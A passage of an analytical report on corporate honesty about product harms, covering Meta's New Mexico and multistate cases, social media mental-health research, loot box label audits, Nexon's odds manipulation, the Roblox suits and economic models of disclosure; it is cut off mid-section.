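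New Mexico's standard jury instruction sets a modest test for cause. A cause can act together with others, as long as it is a "significant link" to the injury. The judge accepted that abuse, violence, poor neighbourhoods and underfunded schools also damage young people's mental health in New Mexico, and that American teenagers use other platforms more. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73% used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. He thought none of this excused Meta, because several companies can each be liable for the same harm, as polluters can for the same dirty air. He gave weight to school staff who said that Instagram caused them more trouble than any other platform.

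The ruling cites Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science who testified for the state. He estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. That was 21% of those with at least one concern. The corresponding shares were 26% for symptoms of depression and 20% for symptoms of anxiety. These estimates cover all social media, not just Meta's platforms.

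Such estimates depend on a calculation called the attributable fraction. Ward drew on a 2023 state survey in which, according to another exhibit, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than students who used it less. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 1,000 students are heavy users, and that 25% of the light users have symptoms:

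1. Among the 500 light users, 125 have symptoms.
2. Among the 500 heavy users, the rate is 36% higher, or 34%, so 170 have symptoms.
3. If heavy users had the light users' rate, the total would be 250 instead of 295.
4. The 45 extra cases are about 15% of the total, and the calculation attributes them to heavy use.

The arithmetic is sound only if heavy use causes the difference. If depression leads teenagers to spend more time online, some or all of the 45 would have been depressed anyway. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey and also reviewed the medical literature, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the heavy use or the depression came first.

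Three experts for Meta testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm. The judge called their analysis too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole, but he did not point to any study they had misread. He also remarked that none of the three regularly treats patients, which carries little weight because the state's own numbers came from a specialist in statistical modelling. But he wrote that even without those numbers, features that count popularity and encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep.

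The evidence on sexual exploitation was more direct, because the harm did not have to be inferred from averages. In an internal test in June 2019, Meta found that 26% of the accounts its systems recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. When a recommendation puts an adult in touch with a child whom he then abuses, each step can in principle be traced. Meta's share of the total harm is less clear. The state's own representative testified that criminals who commit sextortion mainly use Snapchat.

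Meta told Source NM that it would appeal this ruling as well. Biedscheid also ordered warnings on the platforms and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) pointed out that nobody knows yet whether these measures will improve anyone's mental health.

### Why the largest settlement proves the least

The states' federal case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and ended in a settlement eight days later, before the jury reached a verdict. The attorneys general had alleged that Meta designed features that drive compulsive use, lied about the safety of Facebook and Instagram, and illegally collected data from children under 13. Meta agreed to pay 47 states between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, a range CyberInsider attributed to New Jersey's attorney general. Part of the higher sum depends on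 whether TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms. Meta has not admitted wrongdoing, according to Orlando Weekly. The judge approved the settlement the day it was reached, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

An innocent company might also have agreed to pay this much, so the payment does not establish guilt. According to Ortutay, Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought such a sum unlikely, if not impossible, but $17.1 billion is only 1.2% of it. On expected cost alone, a company that saw even a 2% chance of the full penalty would have done better to settle. Meta also pays over ten years, and its revenue in 2025 alone was $201 billion.

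Two of the settlement's terms may produce better evidence than the trial would have. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and may take concerns to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta will also give a new research foundation data from users who consent, though teenagers who consent may differ from those who do not. The settlement also forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. Florida, Texas and New Mexico did not join the settlement. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, and Florida's attorney general said he would take Meta to trial.

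### The $25 billion judgment

The largest penalty imposed by a court, rather than agreed in a settlement, came from New Mexico's second case against Meta, which did not concern young people's mental health. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

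The statements date from 2010 to 2021, and many came from Zuckerberg and Sandberg. Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that Judge Francis Mathew found Facebook continued to make promises after its own employees had warned that it could not keep them. After the scandal, for example, Facebook promised to tell users when apps had misused their data, but it notified them about two apps out of thousands.

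The jury counted almost 43.9 million violations in a state of about two million people. The count reflects the expected audience of each statement, not individual victims, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been about $219.5 billion, but Mathew reduced it to $25 billion. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. It told ABC News that it would appeal and that the lawsuit was an attempt to "impose a tax on speech".

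The appeal may well reduce the penalty, since Meta argues that it breaches constitutional limits on excessive fines, but a smaller penalty would leave the 26 findings in place. Meta also objected that New Mexico never showed that any resident saw the statements, relied on them or suffered from them. If that is correct, it matters for the penalty, but a statement can be false whether or not anyone acts on it. This is the most useful of the four cases for judging whether to trust what Meta says, because the jury ruled on specific statements and on whether the company made them wilfully.

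### How large is the effect on mental health?

Haidt made the best-known case for a large effect in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that teenage depression and anxiety rose in several countries in the early 2010s, when social life moved onto smartphones, that girls suffered most, and that no other explanation fits so many countries at once. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who has often worked with him, made a similar case as a witness for New Mexico. The state's own data fit this timing only loosely. Major depressive episodes among young people, both there and nationally, rose at a fairly steady rate from 2009 to 2023, apart from a sharper increase during the pandemic.

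Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that the studies mostly show correlations, and that young people who already have problems may use social media more. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, released *Social Media and Adolescent Health* in December 2023. Their committee found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. It did not conclude that social media is safe, and it described both harms and benefits for particular groups.

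Much of the argument is about how to analyse the same data. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and calculated that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) objected that this combined social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. They found typical associations between 0.11 and 0.24 when they looked only at girls and social media in the same kind of data.

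A later meta-analysis, *Social Media Use and Internalizing Symptoms in Clinical and Community Adolescent Samples* (2024), produced an estimate nearer the low end. Fassi and colleagues, including Orben, pooled 143 studies of more than a million adolescents. Time on social media had a correlation of about 0.08 with symptoms such as anxiety and depression. But Orben does not think the effect is the same for everyone. In a 2022 study of British data, she and her colleagues found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages, including 11 to 13 for girls.

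Experiments can provide stronger evidence of causation. Economists have run much larger versions of the study that Meta abandoned in Project Mercury. They report their results in standard deviations, which measure how much people ordinarily differ from one another.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Change in well-being or mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | US adults who left Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and others who stayed | 0.09 better after leaving |
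| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | US adults who left for six weeks before the 2020 election, and others who left for one | 0.06 better without Facebook, 0.04 better without Instagram |
| Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) | Students at US colleges before and after Facebook arrived there, 2004 to 2006 | 0.085 worse after it arrived |

Expectation effects, which Meta blamed for its Mercury result, are much less of a problem in the college study because the students had not signed up for an experiment about quitting. All three studies point to harm, but the effects are small. None of them tested children, and Facebook in 2005 had little in common with Instagram today.

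Pooling experiments has not ended the dispute. *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* (Ferguson, 2024) combined 27 of them and found an average effect of about 0.09, which could not be distinguished from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch answered that Ferguson had included very short experiments, in which people who quit social media may feel worse for a few days, as smokers do when they quit. Haidt also argues that experiments on individuals miss the main damage, because a girl who leaves Instagram while all her friends stay may be lonelier, whereas a whole class leaving together might do better. That is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because few researchers can take an entire community offline.

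A small average effect can still harm many people. Suppose 10% of teenagers would be depressed without social media, and that social media raises everyone's symptoms by 0.1 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the depressed share rises to about 12%, so roughly one case in six would be due to social media. A researcher could call this effect tiny and a judge could call it a public health problem while agreeing on the facts.

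Ward's figures for New Mexico still look high by this standard. If one in ten young people has an additional concern, and this group makes up 21% of those with any concern, then nearly half of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds have at least one. Raising the share from about 38% to 48% requires an average shift of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, several times what the experiments on adults found. Years of use at a vulnerable age could have a bigger effect than a few weeks off social media in adulthood. The survey comparison may also count some unhappiness that social media did not cause. The evidence gives some confidence that there is a small average harm, but only tentative support for a large one.

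### Industry ties among researchers

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) found that about half of the social media research in leading journals had ties to the industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were not disclosed in the published papers. Reviewers and editors often had undisclosed ties too. Research with industry ties got more attention from the press and policymakers, and was less likely to examine the effects of the platforms' design.

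A researcher's tie to a company does not make a result wrong. The 2025 deactivation study was an openly declared partnership with Meta, and it still found that people felt slightly better without Meta's products. The greater risk is that ties affect which questions researchers study. If researchers who depend on a company for data tend to avoid studying its recommendation systems, the literature can look reassuring even though every paper in it is honest. Critics of the companies also have interests, since some sell books on the subject or testify for the states. But only the companies control the data that could settle the argument, so their decisions are part of the reason the research is mixed.

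### Can a company deceive people about a risk of unknown size?

Meta often defends itself by pointing out that science has not proved its products harmful. This is a serious argument against the charge that Instagram caused a mental health crisis, but it does not answer the charge of deception, because whether a statement misled people depends on what the company knew when it made it. Even if researchers eventually agree that Instagram's average effect on depression is close to zero, Facebook's one-word "No" to the Senate in 2020 still left out its own research. An unwanted sexual advance to a 13-year-old is also a harm in itself, whether or not it affects her score on a depression scale.

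Uncertainty can even make concealment worse, because parents who cannot look up a settled answer have more need of whatever evidence exists, however weak. The New Mexico jury's count is based on the assumption that thousands of teenagers would have chosen differently if they had known of that evidence.

The deception is more firmly established for some companies than for others. Two juries have found that Meta misled the public, once about risks to young users and once about privacy and content moderation, and both findings face appeals. One jury has found that Google failed to warn YouTube's users, which is a lesser charge than lying. TikTok and Snap settled with Kaley before her trial, so that jury never ruled on what they told the public.

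## How accurate have game companies' safety statements and labels been?

Outsiders usually needed a leak or a lawsuit to check what social media companies said about harm. Video game labels are much easier to check, because anyone can play a game and compare it with its label. Game companies supply most of the information behind these labels, so the labels show how accurately firms describe their own products when mistakes are easy to catch.

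### How a game gets its label

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the American industry's trade association set up, rates games in North America, and Pan-European Game Information (PEGI) rates them in most of Europe. Both have the publisher of a boxed game fill in a questionnaire about violence, sex, gambling and other content, and then check the answers. PEGI's staff look at the game itself, while at least three ESRB raters watch a publisher-supplied video of the relevant content.

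App stores take in too many games for people to review each one. Google Play and several other stores use the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) system, which converts a developer's answers to a single questionnaire into a rating for each region. Nobody has to look at the game before it goes on sale. Apple runs its own rating system.

In April 2020 ESRB and PEGI announced a label, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)", for games with loot boxes, which are purchases whose contents depend on chance. Neither body regarded loot boxes as gambling, so the label did not affect the age rating, and a game rated suitable for three-year-olds could carry it. PEGI's examiners often cannot see loot boxes because the version they test is not connected to the servers that run the in-game shop, so they have to rely on what the publisher tells them.

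### What the label audits found

Leon Xiao, a legal scholar, has led most of the checks on these labels. The largest, *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023), compared ESRB's labels with PEGI's and then examined popular games on Google Play. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) covered the British App Store, and *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) covered South Korea.

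| Audit | Games checked | Missing labels or notices |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao: ESRB against PEGI, September 2022 | 66 games that both had rated and at least one had labelled | 40 lacked one body's label |
| Xiao: Google Play, January 2023 | 100 popular games with loot boxes | 71 |
| Xiao and Park: Google Play in South Korea, spring 2024 | 90 top-earning games with loot boxes | 31 |
| Xiao and Lund: British App Store, second half of 2024 | 81 top-earning games with loot boxes | 62 |

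The first result looks worse than it is because ESRB labels only games that it rated after the announcement, whereas PEGI invites publishers twice a year to label older ones. In Europe, every edition of the football game *FIFA* from *FIFA 15* to *FIFA 22* has the label, but in North America only the last two do. Of the 31 games that both bodies had a fair chance to label, five (16.1%) lacked a label from one of them. Xiao held ESRB responsible for four of these and PEGI for one.

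The ESRB admitted only one mistake, over *Genshin Impact*, a free game that makes its money mainly by selling randomly chosen characters. The publisher had not mentioned these sales in its submission, and the raters did not notice them. The game, one of the most popular in the world, therefore went without the label in North America for more than two years. Xiao could not count any game that both bodies had missed.

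For the Google Play audit, Xiao drew 100 games at random from 173 that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. He played each of the 71 unlabelled games for up to an hour and found that all of them still sold loot boxes. IARC replied that the label applied only to games submitted since February 2022, and it accepted only three of the omissions as genuine. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of lying, since the older questionnaire may never have asked about loot boxes. But parents cannot see when a developer submitted a game, and 29 older games did have the label. Xiao also quickly found 11 unlabelled games released after February 2022, although IARC said developers had submitted many of them earlier.

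The labels improved mainly where he had complained. He sent IARC a list of 84 games, and within weeks 77 of them had labels. *Castle Clash* had 15 separate entries on Google Play, and IARC labelled the English one he had reported but not the others, which had more than 35 million downloads in total. In May 2023 PEGI fined Activision Blizzard and Plaion €5,000 each for failing to declare loot boxes in *Diablo Immortal* and *Hunt: Showdown* (Carter, 2023, *Activision Blizzard fined a staggering €5000 for Diablo Immortal loot boxes*). PEGI can fine a company up to €500,000. Both companies then corrected their store listings, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Activision Blizzard, Plaion fined for not disclosing loot boxes*.

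These figures can be used to estimate how much a parent could infer from a missing label. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) found loot boxes in 77% of the highest-earning iPhone games in Britain. Suppose the same share applied on Google Play, that 29% of games with loot boxes had the label, and that no other games did. Of 1,000 popular games, 770 would have loot boxes, and 223 of those would have the label. Of the 777 games without the label, 547 (70%) would still have loot boxes. A missing label should therefore have lowered a parent's estimate of the chance of loot boxes only from 77% to 70%, while a label made them almost certain. Similarly, if a firm publishes few of its alarms, a published one is much stronger evidence of a problem than silence is of safety.

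In 2022 the British government asked game companies to regulate themselves before it considered a law, and the trade body Ukie published 11 principles that took effect in July 2024. Xiao and Lund tested three of them on top-earning iPhone games. The share of games that mentioned loot boxes on their store page rose from 9.6% to 23.5%, but shoppers had to tap a "more" button to find the notice. No game asked for a parent's consent specifically to buy loot boxes. Even counting games that turn away under-18s altogether, at most 12.5% complied with the consent principle. Ukie had objected to this part of the test in advance because it ignored the parental controls built into phones.

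Before the rules took effect, Xiao had sent Ukie and the government a list of the games that did not meet them, with screenshots. When the researchers checked again, none of the listed games that still sold loot boxes followed both disclosure rules, and Apple had not removed any of them. Xiao also files complaints with regulators, so he is not a neutral observer, and he set the thresholds for acceptable compliance himself. But he publishes his screenshots, and the rating bodies agreed with him about most of the games he reported.

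Since June 2026, PEGI has given any newly submitted game that sells random items a rating of at least 16, according to the law firm Reed Smith. This will affect many sports games that used to have low ratings. PEGI (2026) also planned to start reclassifying some existing games in October. However, Apple's iPhone store and Steam, the largest shop for computer games, don't use its ratings. The new rule makes the label more useful to parents, half of whom say they always follow PEGI's ratings if they know them. It also gives publishers a stronger reason not to disclose sales of random items in PEGI's questionnaire.

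### Nexon and the odds in *MapleStory*

Many countries and app stores require or encourage companies to publish the odds of getting each item in a loot box. Players can easily misread these odds. If an item has a 1% chance, a player needs 100 boxes on average to get it, but 37% of players will not have it after 100 boxes, and 10% will not have it after about 230. In a survey of Chinese players that Xiao and Park cite, most of those who had seen the odds said their spending had not changed as a result, while about 20% said they spent less and about 10% said they spent more.

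Auditors can check whether a company publishes odds, but checking whether the odds are true is much harder. Distinguishing a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance would take well over a thousand purchases. For Nexon, South Korea's largest game company by domestic sales, the evidence came from internal documents that the country's Fair Trade Commission obtained.

Players of Nexon's *MapleStory* bought "cubes", which gave their equipment random new abilities. According to the commission's chronology, reported by the Korean broadcaster JIBS, every ability was equally likely when Nexon introduced cubes in May 2010. That September Nexon secretly made the popular ones rarer, and from August 2011 to March 2021 it made some of them impossible to get. Cubes brought in about 30% of the game's revenue. When players asked about the odds, Nexon internally told staff to hold back replies, because a quick answer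 would only bring the next question sooner.

The Korea Times (2024) reported that Nexon also made a false announcement to players in August 2011. The commission fined Nexon 11.6 billion won ($8.85 million) in January 2024. Nexon said the commission had not sufficiently accepted its explanations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nexon Faces 11.6 Billion Won Fine for 'Probability Manipulation'*. A week later, Nexon stopped selling cubes and switched the feature to a currency that players earn in the game, Asia Business Daily's *Over 10 Billion Won Fine Imposed* reported.

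Nexon is still challenging the fine. The Seoul High Court had planned to rule on 2 September 2026 but reopened the case and set another hearing for 28 October (정, 2026, *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 소송 장기화···28일 다시 법정으로*). The commission's decision is an official finding based on the company's own records, so it is stronger evidence than an allegation, but the court could overturn it.

South Korea began legally requiring game companies to disclose loot box odds in March 2024. Xiao and Park checked one loot box in each of 90 top-earning games that spring and found published odds for 84.4% of them. In Britain, where the industry set its own disclosure rules, 63% of games gave odds for at least one loot box, and only 8.6% gave them for every box the researchers found. The law appears to work better than self-regulation, but Xiao and Park could not establish whether the published Korean odds were correct. South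 Korea has since allowed players to claim triple damages and shifted the burden of proof in such lawsuits to the company, according to the law firm Hwawoo. That helps with the main difficulty in the Nexon case, where only the company had the data.

### Epic Games and *Genshin Impact*

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought two large cases that each involved children's privacy and in-game purchases. Both settled, so no court tested the evidence at trial.

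Epic Games agreed in December 2022 to pay $520 million over *Fortnite*, including a $275 million penalty for alleged violations of children's privacy law. The FTC said Epic had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent and had switched on voice and text chat by default, which put children in contact with strangers. Epic had maintained that *Fortnite* was not directed at children, but the FTC cited the company's own player surveys and its licensing of *Fortnite* toys as evidence that it knew many children played. Employees had urged Epic to change the chat settings as early as 2017.

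The other $245 million was for refunds. The FTC said that a confusing button layout led players to buy things by accident, and that Epic ignored more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. By mid-2025 the FTC had sent players almost $200 million of this money. Epic said that practices long common in the industry were no longer good enough, and it had already introduced stricter default settings for younger players. The case is mostly about design choices and ignored complaints, so it is weaker evidence of false statements than the Nexon case.

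The *Genshin Impact* settlement, for $20 million in January 2025, was more directly about what the company told players. The FTC alleged that the publisher, Cognosphere, misled children and other players about the odds of winning rare prizes and the real cost of those prizes. Players had to convert money through several virtual currencies before opening a loot box, which made the price hard to work out. Cognosphere called many of the allegations inaccurate but agreed to publish its odds and exchange rates and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent.

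### Roblox

More than 100 million active users, many of them children, play games on Roblox that other users have built. The company promotes age-specific accounts, parental controls and chat filters as protection for younger users. These features exist, but people dispute how well they work and whether Roblox exaggerated to parents how safe their children would be.

Louisiana's attorney general sued Roblox in August 2025, alleging that the company had made it easy for sexual predators to reach children while presenting itself as safe. Texas filed a similar suit that November. KSL's *Roblox to pay Kansas AG's office $10M* lists West Virginia, Nebraska and Los Angeles County among the others that have sued. A typical allegation is that an adult befriends a child in a game and then moves the conversation to another app, where parents cannot see it and Roblox's filters do not apply.

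Roblox says it would never knowingly put its users at risk. It has also said that no system is perfect, that offenders adapt to avoid detection, and that it does not allow users to send images in chat. In January 2026 it began requiring users to pass an age check, usually an estimate from a video of their face, before chatting.

Bloomberg Businessweek found that American police had arrested at least two dozen people between 2018 and 2024 on accusations of abducting or abusing victims they had met or groomed on Roblox. These arrests suggest that Roblox's safeguards sometimes failed, but they don't show how often, or whether executives knew their assurances were false.

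Two of the settlements left that question open. In June 2026 Roblox agreed with Mississippi to pay $5 million in penalties and $9 million for digital literacy education, according to KFBK News Radio's *Mississippi AG Settles With Roblox for $14 Million* (2026). Roblox promised to require age verification, improve its detection of grooming, and let parents restrict communication, playing time and spending. It will also leave messages unencrypted so that investigators can read them. In September it agreed to pay Kansas $9.8 million over three years and to fund a $500,000 awareness campaign. By default, users there will be able to chat only within their age group, and Roblox must pay another $10 million if it breaks the terms.

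These payments are small, at less than 1% of Roblox's 2024 revenue of $3.6 billion, and like Meta's settlement with the states, they do not establish guilt. The new safeguards also do not prove that earlier assurances were false. American courts generally do not accept later repairs as evidence of earlier fault, because doing so would discourage companies from making repairs. But the agreed measures show a weakness in the older system, which relied largely on users to state their own age.

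In 2023, Xiao asked IARC, which runs the rating system, to label both Roblox and *Minecraft* for random purchases because users can build and sell their own loot boxes there, but IARC declined. A parent who looked up Roblox on Google Play would have seen no notice of random purchases, although some of the games inside it offered them.

### Is gaming disorder a real illness?

Many independent scientists have shared the industry's objections on addiction, unlike those on labels and odds. The World Health Organization (WHO) included gaming disorder in the latest edition of its International Classification of Diseases, which took effect in 2022. A person with the disorder loses control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite the harm. Long hours of play are not enough for a diagnosis, because the pattern must also seriously impair the person's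 life, normally for at least 12 months.

The Entertainment Software Association, the American trade body behind ESRB, responded in 2018 that common sense and objective research prove games are not addictive. Trade bodies from several countries asked the WHO to reconsider, describing the evidence as contested and inconclusive. The second objection is easier to defend, because inconclusive evidence cannot prove that games are not addictive.

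Researchers also made the more cautious objection. In 2017, 26 scholars, including Andrew Przybylski, published an open letter against the proposed diagnosis. They argued that much of the research was of low quality and that the proposed criteria leaned too heavily on those for drug use and gambling. A keen player may think about games all day without being ill, and someone who plays compulsively may be trying to escape depression. The scholars also feared that the diagnosis would stigmatise ordinary players and lead parents to seek treatment for healthy children.

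Clinicians and other researchers replied that some people were already seeking treatment and a formal diagnosis would help them get it. They also pointed out that the WHO's requirement of serious impairment excludes people who just play a lot. That requirement addresses the worry about keen players better than the worry about depression, because a depressed person who games compulsively may well meet the definition.

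Both sides can accept that gaming disorder affects a small minority. Przybylski and colleagues surveyed about 19,000 people in four countries and estimated that between 0.3% and 1% might qualify under criteria that American psychiatrists had proposed. Stevens and colleagues (2021) later reviewed studies from many countries and put the figure at about 3%, or 2% in the studies with better samples. Xiao and Park cite an estimate of 3.2 billion players worldwide. Even 0.3% of them would be nearly ten million people, though extrapolating from four countries gives only a rough figure.

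Meta's lawyers argued that social media addiction was not a recognised medical condition. That defence is harder for game companies to make because the WHO recognises gaming disorder. A game company can accurately tell parents that experts disagree about how common the disorder is and what causes it, but the research does not support a claim that games are not addictive.

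## Why would a company understate or overstate the danger of what it sells?

Nexon's managers told staff to hold back answers about the odds in *MapleStory*, and Facebook left its own research out of a reply to two senators. Economists would have predicted both decisions from a company that knows more than its audience and earns more when the audience is calm. Since the 1970s, they have used models to work out when such a company tells the truth, when it keeps quiet, and how much its audience can infer in each case. The same models apply to a company that earns more when its audience is alarmed.

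### When talk costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that nobody can check and that the speaker can make without expense or penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of it. A sender who knows a fact describes it to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The two want somewhat different decisions.

Suppose a product's danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the number. A regulator wants the level of precautions to match the danger, while the company wants it 10 points lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual level and the one it wants.

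1. The company cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the regulator believed such figures, a company whose product had a danger of 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add 10, and the company would then report a still lower number.
2. A vaguer report can work. Suppose the company says only "low" or "high", and the regulator takes "low" to mean below 70 and "high" to mean above it. The regulator's best response is the middle of each range, so it sets precautions at 35 or 85.
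3. A company whose product has a danger of exactly 70 wants precautions of 60. Since 35 and 85 are equally far from 60, it does not mind which word it uses. Below 70 the company prefers to say "low", and above 70 it prefers "high", so the regulator reads both words correctly.

This company can credibly report at most two grades of danger. If it wanted precautions only 1 point lower than the regulator did, it could report up to seven, and if it wanted them 25 or more points lower, its reports would carry no information. The model therefore predicts vagueness more than lies, which fits the statements by Meta that a federal judge called "quite generic". *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that such vague reporting is stable and gives a correct proof.

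Suppose instead that the company gains from alarm and wants precautions 10 points higher than the regulator does. The dividing line moves from 70 to 30. The company says "high" whenever the danger is above 30, and the regulator sets precautions at 65. The same warning from the company that prefers calm would have led the regulator to set them at 85. When the alarmist company says "low", the regulator can set precautions at just 15.

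All this assumes that the regulator knows whether the company leans toward understating or overstating the danger, but people disagree about this for AI companies. If the regulator thinks the two leanings are equally likely, hearing "high" moves its estimate to 74.

### Why silence should be bad news, and often is not

A company can say anything in cheap talk, but it would have trouble faking test results and usage figures, though it may keep them to itself. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such verifiable facts to two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's on warranties and product quality and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Both concluded that a company with verifiable facts can be expected to end up revealing them, even if no law requires it.

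Suppose every company tests its product and gets a safety score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each score equally common. Customers pay more for products they think are safer.

1. If no company publishes its score, customers assume the average, which is 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 would earn more by publishing, so they do.
2. The silent companies now have scores of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. Companies with a 3 therefore publish too.
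3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, an average of 1.5, so companies with a 2 publish.
4. Only companies with a 1 are left, and customers can infer their score from their silence.

Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on customers knowing that the company has a score to publish. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that when customers cannot be sure, companies with poor scores can keep them private. Suppose only 500 of 1,000 companies have run the test. The 300 tested companies with a 3, 4 or 5 publish. The 200 with a 1 or a 2 do not, and customers cannot tell them apart from the 500 that never ran the test. The average safety of these 700 companies is about 2.6, so a company with a 1 or a 2 gains by staying silent.

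Until 2021, Haidt did not know that Facebook had its own research on teenagers, so he had no reason to treat the company's silence as bad news. Haugen's leak changed this. Outsiders now know that Meta studies its users, so they can ask what it found.

A senior data analyst at Meta gave another reason for silence. He told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because, after a famous leak, he had seen how such research is "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. His concern has some merit. The slide about "one in three teen girls" shows how easily a figure can be separated from its denominator, and the unravelling argument assumes that customers read results correctly. But a company worried about misreading can publish its methods along with its figures, as Facebook eventually did.

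Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory experiment to test whether people are suspicious enough of silence (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or say nothing, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for a more accurate guess, and the first earned more for a higher one. In theory, by the steps above, every first player with a number above 1 should reveal it.

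Players revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones. Withholding helped them because guessers who saw no number guessed too high on average. The players who withheld numbers had predicted these guesses fairly accurately. Guessers became more suspicious when the experimenters told them the true number after every round.

The participants played for small sums and had no experience of judging companies. But the guessers knew that the other player had a number, so they had more reason to distrust silence than a parent choosing an app, who may not know whether the company has any figures to disclose. Parents also rarely get the quick feedback that helped in the laboratory. Béjar's survey figures, for example, took two years to reach them.

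### Signals that cost something

Even if a company's words prove little and its silence is ambiguous, it can still show what it believes by doing something expensive. Michael Spence worked out the conditions for this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. Employers cannot see which workers are worth a wage of 2 and which are worth 1, so they pay 2 to anyone with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of schooling takes effort equivalent to 1 in wages for an unproductive worker, but only 0.5 for a productive one. If employers require 1.5 units, an unproductive worker would have to put in effort worth 1.5 to gain 1, so he stays out of school, while a productive worker goes because his effort is worth only 0.75. Employers can then identify the productive workers by their schooling, even if it teaches them nothing.

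To be credible, a signal must therefore be both expensive and less worthwhile for a company that is pretending than for one that is sincere. Suppose that a reputation for caution is worth $60 million to any AI company, and that delaying a product costs $100 million. A company that believes the product is safe would lose $40 million by delaying it. A company that expects the delay to prevent $80 million worth of accidents would gain $40 million. The delay is a costly signal because it is worthwhile only for a company that believes the product is dangerous.

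An action that requires a company to give something up shows what the company believes, though the belief may be wrong. Outsiders can infer that belief only if they know what the company gave up. When Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed Muse for safety reasons, nobody outside the company could tell whether Muse would otherwise have been ready sooner, and so whether Meta had given up anything by waiting.

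### When hiding harm pays

Suppose a company learns that its product harms people. Disclosing this would cost it an amount L, mostly in lost sales. If it hides the harm, it has a probability p of being caught and then pays a penalty F. Hiding costs p × F on average, so a company that cares only about money will disclose only if:

pF > L

For a social media company, L, the money it would lose by being candid, depends on how much time people would then spend elsewhere. Béjar told the jury in Oakland that Meta makes no money from people who step away from its product, Ortutay reported. Nobody knows what candour would have cost Meta, but suppose it was $5 billion. If the penalty for hiding the danger was $17 billion, roughly the sum in Meta's settlement with 47 states, hiding it would have been cheaper as long as Meta put its chance of being caught below about 29%.

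The settlement equals about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or about one month's revenue. *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement* (Hong, 2026) calculates that it equals 1.17% of the company's market value of $1.46 trillion. If candour had cost Meta 1% of its revenue every year, at the 2025 level, the total loss would have exceeded the settlement in the ninth year.

The headline sum overstates the payment, partly because it is close to the maximum. The minimum of $12.1 billion would be 6% of revenue. Paying over time would also reduce the value of the payment. If Meta pays $17 billion in ten equal yearly instalments, the total is worth about $13 billion today at an interest rate of 5%.

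But the sum also leaves out much of what Meta's conduct has cost it. The settlement is a larger share of Meta's profit than of its revenue. It also requires a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook and an end to push notifications during school hours, both of which could reduce advertising income for years. Meta also has legal fees and other cases to pay for, including New Mexico's $25 billion judgment.

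No one at Meta knew in 2021 how large F would be, either. Executives deciding what to tell the Senate had no example of a settlement this large over harm to young users, so they may have expected a much smaller penalty. The settlement could change other companies' calculations more than it changed Meta's.

### When it pays not to know

A company can also avoid choosing between disclosing harm and hiding it by never finding out whether its product is harmful. With the same figures for L and F, suppose there is a 50% chance that the product is harmful and a 50% chance that a company hiding known harm is caught.

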